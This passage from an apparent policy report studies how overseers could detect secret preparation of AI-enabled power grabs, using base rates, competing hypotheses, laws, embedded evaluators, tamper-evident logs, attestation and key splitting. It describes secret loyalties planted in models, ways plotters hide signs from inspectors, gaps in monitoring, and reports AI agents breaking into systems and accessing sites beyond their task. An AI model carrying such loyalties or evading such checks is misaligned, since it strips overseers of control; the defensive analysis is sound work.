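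Suppose that plotters show each sign 60 per cent of the time, and that honest organisations show update authority and reserve access 20 per cent of the time each and the other two signs 30 per cent of the time each. These figures produce the ratios above. If the signs occur independently, all four appear together in about 13 per cent of plotting organisations and 0.36 per cent of honest ones. Now suppose that 2 per cent of all organisations, plotters included, have recently tightened their security in a way that produces all four signs. The shares rise to about 14.7 and 2.4 per cent, and the joint ratio falls from 36 to about 6. The odds that an organisation showing all four signs is plotting are then 6 to 999, a probability of about 0.6 per cent.

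Only a small share of honest organisations need to tighten their security to do this, because they vastly outnumber plotters. If 10 per cent of organisations had tightened their security, the joint ratio would be only about 2.

Tighter controls on AI are unlikely to be rare in the coming years. Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials considering whether to restrict open models, limit access to frontier models to trusted partners, and move control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. Leicht doesn't think these moves are Machiavellian or malicious, but he thinks some part of each round usually stays in place, so information becomes more controlled and power more consolidated. There are good reasons for such moves. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that frontier companies'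 security is too weak and that a very powerful system might leak or be stolen while its developer delayed deployment for safety reasons.

Competition can also produce several of these signs without a plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking". They expect decision-makers to come under pressure to replace people with cheaper and better machines, and those who resist to lose out to those who don't. A ministry under this pressure would come to depend on its AI supplier, and fewer of its staff would understand the system, though no one planned either result.

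A common cause also doesn't rule out a plot. A plotter could use a real security scare to gather the control he wants, and his organisation would then look like honest ones that were tightening security at the same time.

### When to inspect and when to accuse

A probability of 0.6 per cent sounds negligible, but it can still justify an inspection. Suppose a look costs 1 unit and a missed case costs 1,000. If the chance of a plot is *p*, looking pays when

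p × 1,000 > 1

so it pays whenever *p* is above 0.1 per cent. At 0.6 per cent the expected benefit is six times the cost, and at 3.5 per cent it is about 35 times. An inspector would even break even by choosing organisations at random, because the assumed base rate happens to equal the threshold.

The calculation assumes that an inspection always finds a plot in time to stop it. If inspections succeed only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 1 per cent, and the organisation at 0.6 per cent is no longer worth inspecting by that method. Lamerton and Roger's failed audits suggest that talking to the finished model could be at least that unreliable. A method that never missed a plot would be worth using on this organisation even at five times the cost.

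An accusation needs far more evidence, because being wrong costs so much more. Suppose a false accusation does half as much damage as a missed case, or 500 units. Accusing then makes sense only if

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 500

which requires *p* to be above one third. Even the higher estimate of 3.5 per cent falls far short. The damage could also include the very thing the accuser fears. A leader who believes that a rival is about to seize power may put allies in charge of the AI companies or take control of their systems first, and would probably think of it as self-defence.

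Routine inspections are less damaging to the companies inspected. If every military supplier gets the same visit each year, a visit implies nothing about the company. Visiting only suspected companies signals suspicion, so inspectors should require stronger evidence before doing so.

### Where a base rate could come from

The 1 in 1,000 in these examples is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Here are the probabilities after an observer has seen all four signs, for other base rates:

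| Base rate | Signs independent (ratio 36) | One common cause (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.036% | 0.006% |

With the costs above, an inspection is worthwhile at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 whether or not the signs are independent, at 1 in 10,000 only if they are independent, and at 1 in 100,000 in neither case. So the inspector needs to know roughly which row applies, but not the exact base rate.

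An inspector estimating how many groups are preparing a power grab can start with past coups, but they are an imperfect guide. Coup attempts occurred in 1.2 per cent of country-years in the 2010s, according to Beger and Ward's data. This figure leaves out preparations that never led to an open attempt. It is also a rate per country rather than per organisation, and it mostly reflects poor autocracies with a history of coups.

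Cases of secret technical control, such as xz Utils and Volt Typhoon, are more like the power grabs this report covers, but we can't calculate a base rate from them. Nobody knows how many similar operations remain undiscovered, or how many software projects and utilities someone would have to check to find them.

No AI-enabled power grab has been recorded, which helps a little in estimating the base rate. A standard rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* trials, its rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. If 20 organisations had each run advanced AI for five years without a case, that would be 100 organisation-years, and the rate would probably be below about 3 per cent a year for each organisation. Every row of the table would still be possible. Even this bound assumes that any case would have been discovered and that today's AI could support a power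 grab.

The remaining source is expert judgement. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk and urges people to examine the pathways and assumptions behind them. Its two writers say they have no expertise in AI, and they draw on long experience of arguments about nuclear power and climate change. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, which supports starting from coups and infiltration. Their criticism also applies to the numbers here if someone uses 3.5 per cent as a finding about a real company, though it applies less if an inspector uses a range of assumptions to see which decisions would change.

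### The November 2026 estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026 and linkposted on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ambitious estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus says the ranges are wide.

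More than half of this risk comes from routes that include a head of government. The two most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. This figure is low mainly because governments can notice when a company in their own country is gaining too much power, and can step in.

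That reason is plausible for a company that grows openly. The dispute over Claude showed how quickly a government can act against a supplier it distrusts, even if courts later fault its actions. Hidden preparation weakens the first half of the reason, because the government might see a successful contractor without noticing what its systems were loyal to. A government that depended on the company might also lose some of its means to stop it.

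*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) gives grounds for more concern about companies. Ajeya Cotra expects people to need AI to defend themselves against AI, until every country's military depends on it completely. In June 2026 she thought the leading companies' products were fairly interchangeable, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. She thinks this dependence would be especially precarious if AI began to improve itself rapidly, and that the leading company could then gain unprecedented power. The two writers could agree about the present and still disagree about how long governments will be able to see what a company is doing and stop it.

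The 23 and 8 per cent estimates cover the whole world over a very long period, depend on superintelligence arriving, and include open takeovers with no hidden phase. They also concern success in controlling humanity's future, which is much more than seizing one country, and they leave out groups that prepare and fail. Neither figure is therefore the chance that a particular organisation is preparing a power grab this year.

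The 8 per cent estimate implies very different yearly rates per company, depending on how the risk is distributed. Spread evenly over 20 companies and 25 years, it comes to about 1 in 6,000 a year for each company. If all of it falls on three companies during three critical years, the rate is about 1 in 110. The lower rate supports ignoring the four signs, while the higher one supports inspecting at the first of them. The concentrated distribution seems more realistic, because Davidson and colleagues and Banerjee both expect the danger to rise sharply once AI automates AI research.

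### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), designed the analysis of competing hypotheses for analysts whose evidence fits several explanations. He described the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts first list all the reasonable explanations, then check how well each piece of evidence fits each one, instead of choosing the explanation that seems most likely and collecting evidence for it, as they often do. The best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it. Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have.

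Here is the method applied to a ministry's AI supplier, where one person now controls all updates:

| Question | Secret preparation | Security tightening | Too few staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one person control updates? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the company explain why, in terms someone can check? | Vaguely, or the explanation fails when checked | Yes, at least to people with clearance | Yes, and the vacancies are real |
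| Does the arrangement end or come up for review? | No, or the holder renews it himself | Yes, on a fixed date | Yes, when new staff arrive |
| Can anyone else reverse it? | No | Yes | Yes, perhaps slowly |
| Does someone independent know the details? | No, or only people the holder chose | Yes | Yes, or the company accepts an inspector |

The first row does not help an inspector choose between the explanations, although it probably prompted the investigation. The other rows do, and they apply equally to the other three signs. An inspector could ask the same four questions about an undocumented training run, a sole-supplier contract or an unused administrator account.

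Reversibility is better evidence than an explanation or an expiry date, because an inspector can test it by having someone else take over updates for a week. But a secret loyalty already in the model would remain, so the test shows who controls the system now, not whether someone changed it earlier. Someone independent can also know about past changes, but only if they saw the records as people made them and the holder can't dismiss them.

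An honest security department may also fail some of these questions. Restrictions on the most dangerous models could be permanent for good reasons, and a department may forget to tell the inspector. Failing one question is a reason to follow up with the company. An honest explanation would be much harder to find if the company failed all four and declined to fix any of them.

The table leaves out one explanation, that AI systems are gathering access without any person's orders. A footnote in the forum post *New 80k problem profile* mentions the complaint that most takeover scenarios will involve power-seeking by both people and AI, so the two will be hard to tell apart at the time. No person directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An inspector who assumed someone had might spend weeks investigating an innocent engineer whose account the agents were using.

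Heuer's method doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on a test problem with or without it. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all the steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. It is still a useful reminder to write down the innocent explanations before the investigation begins.

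### A plotter who has read the list

A competent plotter may know which signs inspectors look for. Suppose plotters show a sign 60 per cent of the time and honest organisations show it 20 per cent of the time, a ratio of 3. If plotters learn to hide it two times out of three, they also show it 20 per cent of the time, and the sign no longer helps inspectors tell the two apart. If inspectors have publicised the sign and honest organisations haven't changed their habits, plotters could even end up showing it less often than honest organisations, which would make it evidence of innocence.

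Some signs are harder to hide than others. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for American military intelligence, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that analysts should look closely at unusual preparations, because those who wait for proof of an enemy's intentions will warn too late. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union called up reservists and took trucks from farms during the harvest, and that August it invaded Czechoslovakia. It could easily describe the preparations as a logistics exercise, but it couldn't avoid taking trucks that its army needed.

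A plotter can easily fake anything about an AI system that consists only of words or paperwork, such as a stated purpose or a list of approvers. It is much harder for him to hide the lack of a working replacement, or to let someone outside the group keep the records. He could remove these warning signs only by actually accepting a second supplier, an independent log or an approver he can't dismiss, and each would take away some of the control he is trying to build. Inspectors should therefore give these signs the most weight, and they lose little by publishing them.

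The absence of signs is weaker evidence than their presence. With the invented figures above, finding none of the four signs lowers the probability that an organisation is preparing a grab from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12,000, but only if plotters make no effort to hide. If they hide well enough to look like everyone else, finding no signs leaves the probability at 1 in 1,000.

A lack of warning signs is reassuring only if somebody looked for them. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of that year. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the company had not noticed at the time. The agents were not part of a power grab, but if a company can miss its own systems' visits to government websites, its assurance that it has seen nothing suspicious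 isn't worth much.

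## How the signs could be tracked, and by whom

Governments and AI companies have examined advanced models much more closely since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI agents broke into other people's systems. Their new rules and inspections are meant to catch AI that misbehaves, not people who secretly prepare to seize power with it, but some could still reveal traces of such preparation.

### State and European laws

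California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that found a planted loyalty before anyone had used it would therefore usually have no duty to report it.

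Developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are the closest thing the law requires to a report on reserve access. But the law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a bloodless coup might not meet either threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect how the rest of the United States and other countries govern AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties and a 72-hour limit for incident reports, and provides for an oversight office that could ask follow-up questions.

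The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and request access to its source code. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to assessing four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A loyalty that the developer's chief executive planted in a model doesn't clearly fall under any of these. The Act also exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems a plotter would most want to control.

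### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls on their models, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

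The planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model secretly loyal to the head of its company could meet that requirement for years, because it would need only the access its customers had given it.

The administration has also been deciding how companies should report incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy had failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Super Intelligence Force, Trump's newly created task force, responded that disclosure was a national security obligation. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates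 AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

The details were still unsettled weeks later. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days under its charter to work out how the government should handle AI, and that no new laws or rules were discussed at its first formal meeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had argued for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, took charge of the reporting system. Federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. On 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael was still describing progress on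 reporting standards in mid-November.

By then officials were also urging agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months to encourage companies to report them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which draws on Bloomberg. Offering this protection in exchange for reports is reasonable for accidents, but it should not protect anyone who deliberately tampers with a model or hides tampering.

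Even strict incident-reporting rules would miss most hidden preparation. For example, a chief executive could quietly become the only person able to approve updates without causing an incident.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice such a change. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the company's allocation of computing power. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

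ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of finished models, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

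The terms are narrower than the pledge suggested. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff involved, who get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

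Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that Apollo's team will have four months. It says OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which staff the team can speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

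Even with better access, evaluators could miss a secret loyalty. Apollo checks whether a model works against its developers, but if the head of the company ordered the secret loyalty, the model would be doing what its most powerful developer wanted.

### What each sign would trigger today

The table matches the four signs with these laws and bodies. Nobody has tried the rules on a real case, so the entries are judgements about how the rules would work.

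| Sign | Who might notice now | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained concentration of update authority | Auditors hired under the accord, if their task includes access rights; embedded evaluators who can see code and monitoring systems | Emergency routes that nobody has used, and control over copies that customers run themselves |
| Opacity about training changes | METR, for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the European Commission, if it asks | Small training runs for one customer, and evidence that the company withholds |
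| Exclusive integration | Readers of the US government's list of its AI uses; courts, if a dispute reaches them | Military and intelligence uses, and how long a replacement would take |
| Reserve access | California's Office of Emergency Services, through summaries of internal risks; Transluce, for the models it can see | One executive's unmonitored account, or a model that nobody has disclosed |

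No body in the table has the job of looking at all four signs together. The accord's auditors could do it most easily, because the companies are still deciding what those auditors will examine.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Overseers need a record of changes that the developer can't edit afterwards, similar to the public logs of website certificates. Browsers check these certificates to decide whether a site is genuine. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false ones, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browsers such as Chrome now reject new certificates that don't come with proof of entry in public logs. Someone can still issue a false certificate, but the site's owner can find it in the logs.

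A log for AI systems could work like this:

1. An engineer writes a record of what changed, why, and who approved it. It includes the digital fingerprint of the new model file.
2. Each approver signs the record with a private key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it.
3. The developer sends the record's fingerprint to a public log, which adds it at the end and returns a receipt.
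4. Independent organisations regularly check that the log still contains everything it contained before.
5. The customer's servers refuse to load a model without a valid receipt.

Each entry also depends on the one before it. If H is the function that calculates fingerprints, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Altering record 3 changes h₃ and every later fingerprint. The log's operator could recalculate them all, but the new ones wouldn't match the copies outsiders kept. Real logs usually arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes only about 20 fingerprints.

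Without the fifth step, a developer could leave a change out of the log. Logged descriptions could also be false. An engineer could record a planted loyalty as "improved handling of corporate returns", so inspectors would still need to repeat some changes and compare the results.

### Approval by several people

The server that loads a model can also require several signatures. Suppose five people can approve changes and any three must sign. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being in a plot, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are is

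10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

With a single approver, it would be 10 per cent. Requiring all five signatures would cut it to 1 in 100,000, but any one of the five could then block an urgent repair. The calculation is too optimistic if they share a boss.

The list of valid keys needs the same protection, because an administrator who can edit it without anyone else's approval can add three keys of her own and meet the quorum by herself. Changes to the list should require three signatures from the current approvers and an entry in the log.

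### Checking which model is running

A developer could log one model and run another. Remote attestation can help customers detect this by letting a computer prove what software it has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the computer's chip. As the computer starts, it records fingerprints of its software, and that software can then record fingerprints of the model's weights and system instructions. The customer sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number together with the fingerprints, so nobody can reuse an old answer. The customer then checks the signature and looks for the fingerprints in the log.

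Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, already works on this principle. A device sends data only after verifying that the server runs software Apple has listed publicly.

Attestation would have detected a swapped model, but it would not have exposed the drones in the Project Prometheus story, because they ran exactly the model the military had approved. Customers also have to place some trust in the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to machines have extracted attestation keys or forged attestations, and a supplier with its own data centre has that access. Customers could reduce this risk by running sensitive systems on their own machines.

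### A register of AI contracts

The US government's published list of AI uses is a start on tracking exclusive integration, but it leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A useful register would state, for each function that can't safely stop:

- the supplier, and any company whose model runs underneath the supplier's product
- who can alter or withdraw the service remotely
- how long a replacement would take, and how long the function can pause
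- when staff last worked without the system
- any exclusivity clause, and who agreed to it

The second half of the first item would have shown the Pentagon's leaders early that Maven depended on Claude. A hostile state could use the register as a list of targets, so the military part would have to stay secret. A legislative committee could read that part and publish totals, such as how many critical functions have only one ready supplier and whether that number is rising.

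### People who can speak up

Logs and registers are reliable only if people fill them in truthfully. Employees may notice false entries long before inspectors do, but they need protection if they report them. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports. If a report accuses a director, the company must leave that director out of its regular updates on such reports.

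The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs servers and notices a model with only one user may not be covered. Federal law could go further. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that protection for AI whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports to Congress could win very large majorities in both parties, though he is less sure of this than of support for better security against theft. Without such majorities, a presidential veto could stop either measure.

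Even modestly better protection could make plots harder to hide. In the earlier illustration, three plotters had a 48 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year. If better protection raised each person's monthly chance of exposing the plot from 2 to 5 per cent, their chance of staying hidden would fall to about 16 per cent.

Embedded evaluators could also be an easy first contact for a worried employee, but only if any employee can meet them privately. If the company chooses who speaks to the evaluators, as OpenAI will with Apollo's team, it can leave out an engineer who has concerns to report.

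### Reports on how much of AI development is automated

Whistleblowers become rarer as AI takes over the work. This strengthens the case for Apollo Research's proposals that companies should tell governments how much of their development they have automated and list the decisions they reserve for humans. A group of researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has made a similar request in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), they warn that people who withdraw from the research may lose the chance to spot problems and the skill to fix them.

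*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests metrics such as how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital rather than people, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. It recommends that both companies and independent organisations track them. The indicators in *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, include signs of automation inside companies and benchmarks of what AI can do.

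These measures describe a company's average, but a secret loyalty might require only one stage of development to run without people. A company that automates a quarter of its research could still keep humans in charge of every release, while one that automates far less could leave final training to a system that one director instructs. The reports would be more useful for this purpose if they gave, for each stage, the number of people who must act and the number who can see what happened. An inspector could then use Apollo's list of reserved decisions to see where a fall to zero in these numbers mattered most.

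### Choosing what to watch

Overseers can't watch everything, and they have no past cases to teach them what matters. One approach is to combine several measurements into a single index, which is easy to follow over time. In 2025 Rachel Kim and colleagues proposed an AI Power Disparity Index, meant to show how power is shifting among those who shape AI. But a combined score can hide the measurement that matters. Suppose inspectors score two suppliers from 0 to 10 on each of the four signs. One scores 5 on everything, and the other scores 2, 2, 2 and 10. The first has the higher average, but the second needs an urgent visit because of its 10. An early warning system should therefore publish the separate scores and use the combined score only to describe general trends.

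Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021) describes another method, designed for spotting transformative progress in AI. Experts first name the milestones that might lead to an outcome, then together draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to any others it makes possible. The best early warnings, or canaries, are milestones that many others depend on.

Experts might map how one step in hidden preparation makes others possible. The power to edit monitoring records might let someone use a model unobserved, train one without a log entry, and deploy the result. An undeclared contract clause might lead only to dependence on one supplier. The power to edit records would then be the better early warning sign, though inspectors would still ask about the contract.

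The experts would be drawing these arrows from imagination and might share blind spots, so the group should include coup scholars, procurement officers and auditors as well as AI researchers. It could also test its map in an exercise where volunteers try to gain secret control of a copy of a ministry's system while inspectors look for them. Visits to ordinary organisations would show how often the same signs appear innocently. The exercise and visits could replace some of the invented likelihood ratios with rough measurements, though volunteers who have only a week and don't risk prison may behave differently from real plotters.

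### When the government is the suspect

Most of the new American arrangements report to people who answer to the president. The director of national intelligence heads the Super Intelligence Force, and a Pentagon official is designing its reporting system. The Justice Department's AI task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These are normal ways to coordinate a large government, and nothing suggests that anyone is misusing them. But if a president or senior official were preparing a power grab, early reports of it would go to the plotters or their colleagues.

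Companies could send every report to the executive and a legislative committee at the same time. The committee may be partisan, but a plotter can't dismiss an opposition party. In a federal country, state governments offer another route, though state officials may also be partisan. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He did not need a federal prosecutor's permission.

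This doesn't work well for classified systems, because a state attorney general usually can't see them. Cleared legislators and judges are the main alternative to the executive, and they need their own technical staff so that they don't have to rely on the Pentagon to explain its own logs.

### Who watches the monitors

Evaluators need wide access to do their job. METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. An intelligence service would want to place an agent in a team with that access, and evaluators could also use what they learn to help a rival or a plotter.

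Most of this risk comes from powers that evaluators don't need. They can read records without permission to change a model, and they can run tests on the company's machines without taking the weights. Their access should expire when the assessment ends, and someone outside their organisation should log what they open. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address the less obvious risk that hoping for a job at the company may bias an evaluator.

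Somebody also has to vet the evaluators. OpenAI's right to approve them is a sensible defence against spies, but the company could also use it to keep out the most persistent investigators. A developer could instead have a limited number of rejections and explain each one in writing to a board committee or a judge.

Monitors may also depend on AI they can't fully check. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. If the agents came from the company under investigation, a secret loyalty in them could affect the inquiry. Investigators should give at least part of the material to another developer's model and read a random sample themselves.

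### What disclosure gives away

A detailed public record of changes to a military AI system would help foreign hackers, so the public part of the log can consist of fingerprints, which show that a change happened but not what it was. If a record is short or predictable, an outsider could calculate the fingerprints of likely guesses until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it. When the developer later reveals the record and the number, anyone can confirm that it has not rewritten the entry.

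A burst of updates to the log could still reveal that an army has found a weakness or is preparing an operation. To reduce this risk, entries could be published in weekly batches, while cleared inspectors see them immediately.

### Splitting custody

Some records, such as the sealed logs of a chief executive's conversations with an AI system, are too sensitive to entrust to any single overseer. A method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can divide the key to such records among several holders.

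The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x. She gives four custodians the points (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and (4, 19), then destroys her notes. The first and third custodians can calculate the slope, (16 − 10) / 2 = 3, and follow the line back to x = 0, where y is 7. One custodian can't do this alone, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use a special arithmetic with very large numbers, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. Using a curve instead of a line can raise the number of shares needed to three or more.

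The four custodians could be a legislative committee, a court, an independent auditor and a foreign partner, such as an allied country's audit office. But a governing party may control the committee, a leader may have appointed the judges, the auditor may depend on the company's fees, and the ally has its own interests.

If any two of the four shares can open the records, a plotter must control three custodians to keep them closed. If opening takes three shares, controlling two custodians is enough. Requiring two shares suits sealed logs, where the main danger is that nobody ever reads them, while requiring three suits the power to approve an update, where the main danger is improper use. Under the two-share rule, a government that had captured its legislature and courts over several years still could not keep the logs closed, because the auditor and the ally could open them.

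Many governments would refuse this arrangement because it would let two outsiders read secret files without domestic consent. As a compromise, the ally's share could open only a list of who had unmonitored access and when, not the conversations. That list would often be enough to justify an investigation.

### What should follow an alarm

Overseers need to know in advance how to respond to a sign, or the first person to panic will make the decision. The steps in the table are a proposal. The early ones take little effort because most alarms will be false, and the later ones need a judge's approval because they can do serious harm.

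| Level | What the overseer has found | What should follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One sign without an adequate explanation | A written question, a deadline for the answer, and an order to keep the records | The auditor |
| 2 | Several signs, or a refusal to let anyone check an answer | Inspection of logs, accounts and computing records; a trial week without the system | The auditor, after telling the legislative committee |
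| 3 | Good evidence of a secret change or hidden access | Independent approvers take over updates; a second supplier takes on critical functions; witnesses receive protection | A court, for a fixed period |
| 4 | Evidence that someone is about to use the control | Isolate the affected systems, switch to backups, and warn officers and the public through other channels | Officials from two branches of government, named in advance, with a court review within days |

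The system may need urgent security repairs, so Level 3 should let independent approvers allow those updates and refuse the rest. The company should get its authority back automatically at the end of the period, unless the investigators persuade the court to extend the period.

Level 4 is dangerous because a coup could look much like it. A minister might announce that a rival had compromised the army's AI, then cut the army's communications and take command himself. Soldiers and broadcasters would need a way to tell a real alarm from a false one within minutes. The officials who can declare Level 4 could each hold a signing key, and every barracks and broadcaster could have a device that checks their signatures without using the suspect network. An alarm signed by only one official would then have no effect. The officials would need to rehearse this at least once a year, with some deliberately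 false messages.
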